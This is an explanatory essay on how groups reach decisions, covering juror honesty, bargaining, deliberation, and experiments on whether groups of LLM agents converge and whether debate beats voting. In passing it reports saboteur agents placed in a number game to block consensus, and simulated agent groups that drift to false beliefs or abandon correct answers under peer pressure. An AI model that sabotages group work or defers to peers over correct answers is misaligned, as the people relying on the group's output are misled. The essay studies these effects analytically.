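Austen-Smith and Feddersen then suppose that jurors don't know each other's preferences. Each juror is cautious with probability q and severe otherwise, and only she knows which she is. Under majority rule, a severe juror with evidence of innocence now takes a risk if she lies. The lie helps her if the other two are cautious and have evidence of guilt. But they may be severe and have evidence of innocence, and then they would convict because of her false report alone, which none of the three would want. She does better to tell the truth if

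(1 − q)² · [p³ + (1 − p)³] ≥ q² · p(1 − p).

The left side is the chance that the lie backfires, given her own evidence, and the right side is the chance that it helps. If 70% of jurors are cautious and evidence is right 80% of the time, the left side is 0.047 and the right side is 0.078, so she lies. If evidence is right 90% of the time, the values are 0.066 and 0.044, and she tells the truth.

Under unanimity the risk disappears, because she can block a conviction with her own vote if the others turn out to have evidence of innocence. The veto protects her from the consequences of her own lie, so she can say whatever is most likely to persuade the others. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this holds well beyond three jurors. Full honesty under unanimity is possible only if everyone knows that all the members would agree if they saw all the evidence. Whenever full honesty is possible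 under unanimity, it is also possible under every other threshold.

The theorem rules out complete honesty but doesn't determine how much members would still reveal. It also assumes that nobody can check anyone's evidence. In the example, majority rule loses its advantage if the jurors speak in turn, because a severe juror who speaks last and has just heard two reports of guilt knows that her lie can't backfire. Later speakers in a debate where agents answer in turn are in the same position.

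Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that, under majority rule, members may share less evidence if they have to declare their biases before the discussion, because their honesty depends on not knowing who is on their side. Showing every agent the others' instructions could have the same effect. But a listener who doesn't know a speaker's bias can't correct for it.

### When the voting rule stops mattering

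Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, place no limits on how the jurors talk. They find that the same set of results is possible under every voting threshold that doesn't require unanimity to convict or to acquit. A jury of twelve that needs two votes to convict could reach the same verdicts as one that needs eleven. The jurors settle the matter while they talk and then all vote the same way, so nobody can change the result by switching alone. When either verdict requires every vote, a single juror can still break the agreement, so unanimity allows only some of the results that the other rules allow.

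A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence of what people want than it looks. Gerardi and Yariv describe twelve jurors with no private information, nine of whom want to acquit and three to convict. Under any of the intermediate rules, all twelve voting to convict is an equilibrium, because no juror gains by switching alone. This looks like the concession described in the first section, but nobody has pressured anyone.

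Gerardi and Yariv don't expect real juries to do this, and use the example to show where the basic result is fragile. If jurors refuse to cast a vote that could only hurt them, the verdict depends on the threshold again. The jury convicts if the rule requires three votes or fewer, and acquits if it requires more. The rules become equivalent again if no juror is a partisan, meaning that what the others know could change any juror's mind, and if each juror's own information is sometimes decisive for her.

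Talking has also made the voting rule matter less in laboratory experiments. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) tested groups with either shared or conflicting interests, which decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different results, in the direction theory predicts. Discussion significantly reduced these differences and made decisions more efficient under every rule.

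People were also more honest than the models predict when their interests conflicted, but less honest than predicted when their interests coincided. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested groups of three and six people. Under a unanimity rule, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence. According to Gerardi and Yariv's review, when the groups could take a straw poll before voting, subjects tended to reveal their information, but not as fully as Coughlan's theory predicts for people who want the same thing.

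### The fallback and the cost of delay

In these models, a group that abolishes voting and decides to talk until everyone agrees has adopted the unanimity rule, so every member has a veto. A member who likes what happens without an agreement loses nothing by using it.

Say two research teams send agents to divide 100 hours on a shared computer. If they fail to agree, team A gets 60 hours, team B gets 10, and the other 30 go unused. Neither team will accept less than it would get without a deal, so they can only negotiate over the remaining 30. If they split those equally, A gets 75 hours and B gets 25. If each team's fallback were 10 hours, the same reasoning would give them 50 each, even though neither team's need for the computer had changed.

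Patience has a similar effect. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two parties who take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Suppose the teams get nothing until they agree, and each round of delay reduces the value of A's share by 10% and B's by 20%. If A makes the first offer, it proposes 71.4 hours for itself and 28.6 for B, and B accepts at once. B could refuse and get 35.7 hours in the next round, but after the 20% loss those would be worth the same to B as 28.6 hours now. If B goes first, A still gets 64.3 hours. If delay reduces the value of both shares by 10%, whoever goes first gets 52.6 hours.

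A limit on the number of rounds also changes the result. If the talks end after five rounds and the teams get nothing without an agreement, whoever makes the fifth offer can in theory demand almost everything. An agent doesn't get tired, but costs and limits can still come from outside. Someone may be paying for its messages or waiting for its answer, and an agent told to finish quickly is in B's position.

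Delay has drawbacks, but a group can use the time to learn more. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that repeatedly chooses between deciding now and gathering more information. In their model, rules that require wider agreement lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* reports similar results from experiments, where groups under majority rule made especially hasty and inaccurate decisions.

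The model of Chan and colleagues gives the best argument in this literature for requiring everyone's agreement. It doesn't contradict Austen-Smith and Feddersen, because the two models describe different situations. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's jurors hold private evidence and can lie about it, whereas Chan and colleagues' committee collects information together, and the main danger is that it stops too early. Agents that look things up as they talk are closer to that committee, while agents that each hold a client's confidential file are closer to the jury.

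### Whether talk changes what people want

All these models treat preferences as fixed. Evidence can change a juror's verdict, but not how much evidence she thinks a conviction requires. Many political theorists consider changing preferences the main purpose of discussion. In the earlier *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002) quote the philosopher Jon Elster on the most ambitious version of this view, in which rational discussion makes it unnecessary to add up preferences.

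Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue more modestly that people who talk may come to agree on what they disagree about, even if they still want different things. This would help with an old problem in voting. In one example of the problem, three people have to decide whether a town should build no library, a small one or a large one.

| | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
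|---|---|---|
| Ana | none, small, large | none, small, large |
| Ben | small, large, none | small, large, none |
| Cem | large, none, small | large, small, none |

Before the discussion, two of the three prefer no library to a small one, two prefer a small one to a large one, and two prefer a large one to none. Whatever the group picks, a majority would rather have something else. During the discussion, Cem comes to see the question as how much to spend, and now prefers a small library to none. The small library then beats both alternatives by two votes to one. Ana, Ben and Cem still have three different favourites, but their preferences are now single-peaked, meaning that the options can be ordered, here from cheap to expensive, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side.

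List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues in small groups with balanced briefing material, and answers again. They measured the share of participants whose rankings fitted a single common order of the options. That share tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received less public attention beforehand and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase.

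The evidence therefore supports discussion before a vote more strongly than discussion in place of one. The discussions made majority decisions more coherent, but most of them would still have left a group that required unanimity without a decision. We also can't tell from the study whether the participants' basic aims changed. Cem may have wanted the same things throughout and learned from the others what a small library could offer.

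### Conditions for useful talks

These results suggest several conditions that a group can meet before it starts talking. The most effective is checkable evidence. Suppose the roofer has photographs of the damaged tiles that he can't fake, and the owner knows he has them. She can then announce that she will replace only the tiles he shows her. He would rather she replace all the damaged tiles than only some of them, so he shows her everything. His bias, which had limited him to two messages, no longer matters. An agent can do the same by quoting a clause from a document the others can open, or by giving a calculation they can rerun. Checkable evidence works less well with someone like the severe juror, who can't pass off evidence of innocence as evidence of guilt but may be able to withhold it.

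The fallback should be clear from the start, and preferably nobody should like it much. In the computer example, team A gained 25 hours from the fallback alone. A fallback of leaving things as they are favours whoever is content with them, as does the Quaker practice of holding a matter over to a later meeting.

The parties should also know how much each of them loses by delay. Rubinstein's teams agree in the first round because both can work out what they would get by waiting. If these losses are secret, a team may hold out just to appear patient, and both teams lose while it does. Imposing the same penalty on both sides for each round removes most of the advantage of being patient.

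Nobody with a strong stake in the outcome should decide when the conversation ends. In the model of Chan and colleagues, all members of a committee with balanced preferences would rather let a moderate chair decide how long to deliberate than follow a rule such as unanimity. Without such a chair, a lottery after each round can decide whether there will be another, so that nobody can plan on making the last offer.

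Finally, the conflict of interest has to be small compared with what is at stake. If it isn't, the group may be able to divide up the agenda. Wolitzky describes Battaglini's result that, when a question has at least two dimensions and two advisers are biased in different directions, the listener can learn everything by asking each adviser only about the combination of issues in which that adviser has no stake. The result is less reliable when the range of possible answers is limited, as it is in most practical questions. If all the agents work for the same person, their designer can give them the same goal, but agents that represent different people will have those people's conflicts of interest.

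## Simulations of whether groups of models converge

The roofer and the jurors had trouble agreeing because they wanted different things. Researchers have also tested groups of agents that have no preference about what the group decides, as long as it reaches a decision. If these groups fail to agree, conflicting interests aren't the reason.

### Settling on a number

In Berdoz and colleagues' game, each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has to agree on one of these starting numbers. In each round, all the agents propose a number at the same time and give a short public reason. They then read the proposals and vote on whether to stop. If no vote to stop reaches two thirds within 50 rounds, the group fails. A group that votes to stop succeeds only if all its agents hold exactly the same number.

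Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without disruptive agents, and 41.6% of them succeeded. Groups running on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for groups on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The success rate also fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few stopped on an invalid number.

Four people could finish this game in two rounds by all switching to the lowest number proposed in the first. The prompt instead tells agents to look at what most of the others are proposing and pick a number that helps the group agree. This helps little at the start, because four random numbers are all different almost nine times out of ten. And because all the agents choose at once, agent A may switch to agent B's number just as B switches to A's.

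Warning agents about possible saboteurs made agreement less likely. With Qwen3-14B, 75.4% of games succeeded when the prompt said that everyone was honest, but only 59.1% did when it said that some agents might be trying to prevent agreement, even though none were. The prompt with the warning is also slightly confusing, because one line says that all agents must propose the same number to win and another says that only the honest ones must. An agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for a saboteur to agree.

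When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs to eight honest agents, even one made success collapse. Saboteurs mostly kept the honest agents from converging before time ran out, and rarely tricked the group into agreeing on an invalid number. A single saboteur's vote couldn't have kept the game going, since six votes out of nine are enough to stop it.

These results come from two small models from the same family, both much weaker than the best current models, so they are poor evidence about what stronger models can do.

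### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, used an even simpler task. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrarily labeled opinions. One agent at a time, picked at random, sees a list of everyone's current opinion and chooses again, without anyone giving reasons. In groups of 50, with about ten turns per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

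For nearly all the models, one formula describes how an agent chooses. Let m be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. The probability that the agent picks the first is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 30 agents out of 50 hold the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. With β at 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. With β at 1, it picks the first opinion 60% of the time, as it would if it copied one member at random. With β at 3, it does so 77% of the time.

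A majority lasts only if β is above 1, and if β is only somewhat above 1, a few agents keep switching. All the agents agree at the same moment only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the measured β falls as the group grows, and the critical group size is where it drops below this rising threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tried. Beyond the limit, the time to unanimity grows exponentially, so in practice the group never becomes unanimous.

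They compare these sizes with the roughly 200 personal relationships that a person can maintain, and suggest that more intelligent agents can coordinate in larger groups. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models and found that some followed the majority less reliably in long lists of opinions, but only when the majority was slim. The models followed a three-to-one majority perfectly at every list length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which reason before answering, showed no decline even with slim majorities. GPT-4o did, but its decline disappeared when Itkin added the tally of opinions to the prompt.

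GPT-4o was equally good at identifying the more common opinion at every list length when that was the only question, and De Marzo and colleagues also found little difference in simple counting tasks. The model can apparently count the list, but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own opinion. These results qualify Itkin's conclusion that the critical group size is a limit on how well a model reads a list.

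Itkin also uses a looser standard of agreement, which only requires β to stay above 1. DeepSeek's β is about 1.9 at every group size, so by this standard DeepSeek groups of any size can agree. But the formula predicts that about 97% of a very large group will be on one side at any time, while the rest switch back and forth. By the stricter threshold of De Marzo and colleagues, DeepSeek groups would stop reaching unanimity at about 45 agents.

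### Inventing a convention

Agents can also converge without seeing the whole group's choices. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 agents play a naming game. Two random agents meet, and each picks one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and its prompt doesn't mention a group.

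With all four models tested, the group settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of them. Groups of 200 did so about as fast. In a two-letter version with Llama 3.1, agents repeated their letter 99% of the time after matching their partner and switched to their partner's letter 97% of the time after a mismatch.

Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. This happened even when individual agents had no favourite at the start. Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often in their first two meetings. But after two mismatches in a row, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry, repeated across the group, made M the usual winner.

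*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens as the group grows. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Talking in pairs could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. When the words were "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

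In small groups, early luck can lead the agents to converge on either word. In larger groups the luck averages out, and above a certain size every group that converges picks the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a later discussion of these experiments, concludes that the same kind of convention may count as a norm in a small group but not in a large one, because the large group could never have settled on anything else.

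Some groups converge without interacting. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents of five models matched in all of their first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. By chance they would have matched one time in ten. Ashery and colleagues had ruled out this possibility by shuffling the list for each agent.

The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results don't show whether a convention emerged or the models reproduced the known outcome of such experiments. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that agents still have to adapt to the names they encounter. That is a fair answer for the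 shuffled letters, since an agent can't predict which letter its group will choose just from knowing that groups converge, but it doesn't address the models that all pick the first name.

### Averaging opinions

Opinions on a scale allow a more exact prediction. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. Suppose A, B and C rate their support for remote work from 0 to 100, and start at 80, 60 and 0. A and C each hear only B, and weight B's opinion and their own equally. B hears both A and C, and gives half the weight to its own opinion and a quarter to each of the other two.

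| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 50 | 47.5 |

The gap between A and C halves every round, and all three approach 50. This is higher than the plain average of their starting opinions, 46.7, because A and C both listen to B, so B's opinion counts twice as much as either of theirs. DeGroot's model therefore predicts both how fast a group converges and which opinion it converges on.

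*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote to their neighbours for 80 rounds about subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia. A second model scored every message from "against" to "for", and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The agents usually converged, and the final standard deviation of their scores averaged 0.083.

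The speed was close to the prediction. In theory, disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. λ₂ tends to be smaller in better-connected groups. For A, B and C, λ₂ is 0.5, so disagreement should halve every round. The prompts told agents how much weight to give their own opinion, which makes the match less surprising. In runs without these numbers, the final standard deviation was twice as high, at 0.165.

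Predictions of whether the groups' final opinions would be for, neutral or against were correct 32% of the time, no better than the 33% expected from guessing. Groups that began strongly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it.

Adding one term to the equation can account for this. Suppose A, B and C run on a model that leans towards 90 on remote work, and in each round they give 80% of the weight to DeGroot's average and 20% to that 90. After two rounds they are at 70.8, 64.4 and 58, and they eventually reach 90 wherever they start. The shared leaning also makes them agree sooner, so the group looks better at reaching consensus. After two rounds the gap between A and C is 12.8, compared with 20 without the leaning.

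Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted equations of this kind to groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding the pull towards a shared opinion reduced the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88%. The fitted weight on an agent's own starting opinion was at most 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of it. On some measures, an equation in which agents ignored each other completely gave the best predictions for several combinations of model and topic. The pull may partly reflect how the researchers turned text into numbers, and they tested only three families of open models.

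Agents' leaning towards a position may not reflect an opinion about the topic. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of agents usually converged within one round on a point that depended on the topic. Pairs using one model, DolphinMixtral, leaned towards agreeing with some statements and also with their negations.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that DeGroot's model fit the behavior of DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly and that of Mistral Large agents worst.

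### Who talks to whom

If agents averaged their opinions as DeGroot supposed, a designer could steer a group by choosing who hears whom. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested this with eight small models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, measuring how each model revised its stated probability for a claim after hearing another agent's in 73,080 exchanges. Depending on the model, between 5% and 24% of revisions moved away from the other agent's opinion, so they were not averages.

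Small shifts add up over a discussion. If each round raises the group's average probability by one percentage point, 30 rounds raise it by 30 points, however the network is arranged. In real groups of 12 agents, rearranging the network moved the final probability for false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured exchanges, four of the eight models usually ended up believing false claims, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. The two smallest models' probabilities rose about equally for true and false claims, which suggests they were simply agreeing.

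Wording also mattered more than the network. Simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents ended at an average of 0.30 when they stated their opinions assertively and 0.61 when they hedged.

Dhayalkar's result covers only where a group ends up, which is narrower than his title suggests. Yazici and colleagues found that better-connected groups converge faster, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) argues that the network does shape consensus in the naming game.

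The effect of stubborn agents also varied by task. In Ashery and colleagues' two-letter game, agents that never changed their letter could win over everyone else, though the share needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter. Dhayalkar's stubborn agents always gave the true answer. When they made up 10% of a simulated group, they moved the group's average by at most 0.15, but for Qwen2.5-3B they cut the share of groups reaching agreement from 90.7% to 16.7%.

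### Agents with different priorities

In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) gave agents partly different aims. Each agent flew a drone over a ten-by-ten grid in which fires and other disasters kept appearing. The agent flying a medical drone, for example, prioritized casualties, and the one flying a logistics drone prioritized supplies. After a discussion, the agents either had to take the same action, typically chosen by majority vote, or each chose its own. Agents that chose separately attended to 95.2% of the disaster cells, compared with 67.9% for those that had to take the same action.

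Much of this difference comes from the task, because a group that has to agree sends every drone to the same cell. Even drones that moved at random covered 75.4%. It is more useful to compare groups that discussed and then chose separately, where those with identical roles covered 91.8% and those with two or three different roles covered 96.8%. Coverage was best when drones averaged two to three and a half cells from the most popular choice, and worse when they all went to the same place or scattered widely.

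Wu and Ito call the freer procedure "implicit consensus", but group members share information and divide the work without ending up saying the same thing. They can't do this with a question that needs a single answer, such as whether the tenant may leave.

### Why some groups converge and others don't

The studies set very different standards for convergence. Yazici and colleagues count a group with a standard deviation of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1 as converged. That is equivalent to about 4 on the scale from 0 to 50 in Berdoz and colleagues' number game, where the group would have failed because agents must match exactly. Moving closer together is also easier than matching exactly, because each small step helps, while in the number game an agent that moves from 12 to 15 may have just left the only other agent at 12.

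The number of options and the order of moves also affect whether agents agree. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only two opinions to choose from and moved one at a time, so there was nearly always a majority to join. Limiting which agents can interact can make agreement harder. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), where each of 16 agents had three neighbours, some groups agreed on a convention and others fragmented.

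Stakes explain less about why some groups converge and others don't, because both the quickest successes and the most frequent failures come from games in which no agent gains more from one outcome than another. Most of these simulations are games of this kind, so we can't infer from them how agents with real conflicts of interest would behave.

Stronger models generally did better at exact matching, but groups of strong models don't always converge. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), groups of six agents exchanged written arguments for four rounds. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 ended with an average spread of 3.0 points out of 100, and those on GPT-5.5 ended with 4.6 points. Groups on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max stayed 59 to 76 points apart.

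A model's response to a single neighbour also did not predict convergence. When one neighbour stated a number, DeepSeek moved 43% of the way towards it and Claude only 15%. How far an agent moved when it faced a whole group arguing in prose did predict convergence. Across sixteen models, those that moved further tended to end with a smaller spread (correlation −0.70).

### Converging on a shared default

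Agents that run on the same model may agree only because each would have given the same answer alone. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent had picked A before meeting any other. Such a group's stated consensus is hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

Yang tests whether members influence each other by averaging or return to the model's default opinion. The test starts groups from different average opinions and plots their final averages against their starting ones. With averaging, a group that starts ten points higher also finishes ten points higher, so the slope is 1. If all members return to the default, the slope is 0.

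On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models tested had slopes near 1 when they exchanged ratings from 0 to 100. Yazici and Probine and their colleagues got different results with older or smaller models that exchanged prose. On whether the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents finished near 0 wherever they started. That answer is correct, but Yang calls it an artefact because the discussion didn't produce it.

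Gemini 3.5 Flash groups had the opposite problem. When asked what share of the Earth's surface is water, they finished at the average of their starting numbers, although the correct answer is about 71%. Qwen groups reached 71% whether they started at 15 or at 90. A slope of 1 shows that members influenced each other, but not that anyone gave a good reason. In a separate check, DeepSeek and Claude agents moved about as far towards a number attributed to no one as towards another agent's opinion.

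## Experiments that compare discussion with voting

Some of the simulated groups in the last section agreed on falsehoods, so agreement alone doesn't show that a discussion helped. To test whether discussion improves answers, researchers compare it with a procedure that takes less computation, in which every agent answers once and the most common answer wins. They mostly use exam questions with an answer key, so they can count how often each procedure is right.

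### Seven rules for ending a discussion

Kaesberg and colleagues kept the agents and tasks the same and changed only the rule that turns a discussion into an answer. Four of the rules were votes. Depending on the rule, an agent could cast a single vote, rank the proposed answers, divide up to 25 points among them, or approve as many as it liked. The other three were the "consensus" rules from the first section, which differ in how many agents must say they agree.

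Kaesberg and colleagues tested knowledge with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; MMLU-Pro, which is harder; and GPQA, written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. They tested reasoning with StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer; the murder mysteries of MuSR; and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. On average, the consensus rules scored 2.8 percentage points higher than the voting rules on knowledge, and the voting rules scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning. The researchers suggest that repeated checking catches factual errors, while voting allows agents to explore several lines of reasoning.

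These averages come from the smaller of two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters. The larger one, with 70 billion, showed a different pattern of results. The table shows average scores in percent and omits approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

| Task | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
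| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Two thirds of the 13.2 points come from MuSR, where the 8B model had trouble following the instructions, both alone and under the consensus rules. The 70B model had no such trouble, and with it consensus scored slightly higher than voting on MuSR. With the 70B model, consensus's lead on knowledge shrinks to 0.7 points and voting's lead on reasoning shrinks to 4.4, and only the SQuAD gap is still large. On SQuAD, at least with the 8B model, consensus groups did worse on questions that have an answer and better on those that don't. The same pattern would appear if they simply said "unknown" more often.

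So there is rather little evidence for the advice to use consensus for knowledge and voting for reasoning. A single 70B agent that reasoned step by step also beat both averages on four of the six sets.

### Agreement in the first round

Groups using consensus rules reached a decision after 1.42 rounds on average, and groups using voting rules after 3.38. Most of this difference comes from the experiment's design, which required the voting groups to talk for three rounds before their first ballot. Under simple voting, 99% of discussions about MMLU questions ended with the first ballot.

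Still, 1.42 rounds is very short. On MMLU, 80% of discussions under the majority rule ended in the first round, and so did 60% of those that needed all three agents to agree. The first agent proposes an answer and the next ones say whether they agree, so a unanimous first round may consist of one answer and two endorsements. The group loses nothing if the other two would have given the same answer alone, but unanimity doesn't show whether they would have or whether they deferred to the first speaker.

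Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that agents often refined the first answer instead of offering their own. When every agent had to draft an answer before reading the others', accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points. It rose by 7.4 points in voting groups whose agents saw only each other's previous solutions. Telling agents to be more critical made little difference.

A vote after a discussion isn't independent of the discussion either. One SQuAD question asked where enclitics, a class of short unstressed words, must appear in an English sentence. The passage described only Czech, so the correct response was "unknown". After three rounds, two of the three agents gave that as their own final answer, and the third, the linguist, gave a wrong one. All three then voted for the linguist's answer. Counting the agents' own answers instead would have produced the correct result.

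### Voting before anyone speaks

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several agents. Five agents running the same model answered each question, and a majority vote on these first answers was the baseline. In the debate conditions, the agents discussed the question for two, three or five rounds before voting. Because these agents also decided by vote, the experiment doesn't test groups that have to reach agreement.

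Across seven sets of questions, agents using Qwen2.5-7B were right 76.9% of the time when they voted without discussion and 73.8% of the time in the best of nine debate settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. A single agent scored 72.1% with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama, so using several agents helped, but most of the improvement came from counting their answers.

With Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic. The first vote was right on 99% of the sums, but the vote after two rounds of debate was right on 76%, because agents talked each other out of correct answers. On the other six sets, the two procedures were nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, voting immediately stayed about two points ahead even when the arithmetic set was excluded.

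Longer debates generally did worse. When Qwen agents could all read each other's answers, their average score fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. On the two sets tried with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates scored within half a point of each other.

### Why counting answers doesn't help on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of how agents update. An agent gives each possible answer a weight, and the chance that it states an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Each time it hears an answer from another agent, it adds one to that answer's weight.

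Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5. It then reads five answers from agents that run on the same model and have the same chance of being right.

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
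| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

The belief may go up or down, but its average is still 0.6. On average the agent hears three right answers and two wrong ones, which gives (3 + 3)/(5 + 5). A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. In symbols, if pₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round t, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything up to round t] = pₜ,

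provided that the agents it hears are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Agents on the same model that all hear each other meet this condition from the start.

Unlike discussion, voting can make a group more accurate without any agent improving. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. Suppose they instead read each other's answers once before answering again, and each is still right 60% of the time. They now tend to be wrong together, so their majority in this example is right only 67% of the time.

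Choi and colleagues also prove that the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of agents grows, if the right answer is the one agents are most likely to give. By the same logic, if agents are most likely to give a wrong answer, adding more of them makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

The model leaves out the arguments. Its agents count how often they hear each answer and never check whether a reason is any good, so every change of mind is what the first section calls adoption without reasons. The theorem shows that a group gains nothing on average from this kind of influence, but it doesn't rule out real agents doing better. In the experiments, though, the average accuracy of individual agents was essentially flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

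To see how much debate could improve accuracy, the researchers made agents keep any correct answer they gave. Average accuracy with Qwen then rose to as much as 83.6%, partly because an agent that keeps guessing will sometimes hit the right answer, and it then had to keep that answer. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answers are correct. Two versions that used the majority's answer as a guide instead reached at most 76.3%, slightly less than voting immediately, without debate.

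### When a minority has the right answer

Voting works worst when only one agent has understood the question. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale result with a model by Hu and colleagues that is more hopeful about debate. In that model, agents' answers reflect how they understand the question, and at least one first answer fits the correct understanding better than any other. The other agents can recognise this answer and move towards it, and under some further conditions debate beats a vote on the first answers. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues assume an informative signal that the martingale result leaves out.

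*When Debate Helps*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), turns this into an exact account of gains and losses. For each question, the first vote may be right, the right answer may be present but outvoted, or nobody may have it. The gain from a debate over the first vote is then

The difference in accuracy between discussion and voting can be calculated from three groups of questions. For questions where the correct answer was outvoted, multiply their share of all questions by the fraction in which discussion recovers that answer. For questions where no one initially gave the correct answer, multiply their share by the fraction in which discussion finds it. Add these two products, then subtract the share of questions where the vote was right multiplied by the fraction of those in which discussion loses the correct answer.

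Suppose a group answers 100 questions. Its first vote is right on 70, at least one outvoted member has the right answer on 12, and nobody has it on 18. If the group then debates and corrects its answer on 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18, but switches to a wrong answer on 3 of the 70, it gains four correct answers overall. If it switches to a wrong answer on 8 of the 70 instead, it ends up with one fewer correct answer than it had after the vote.

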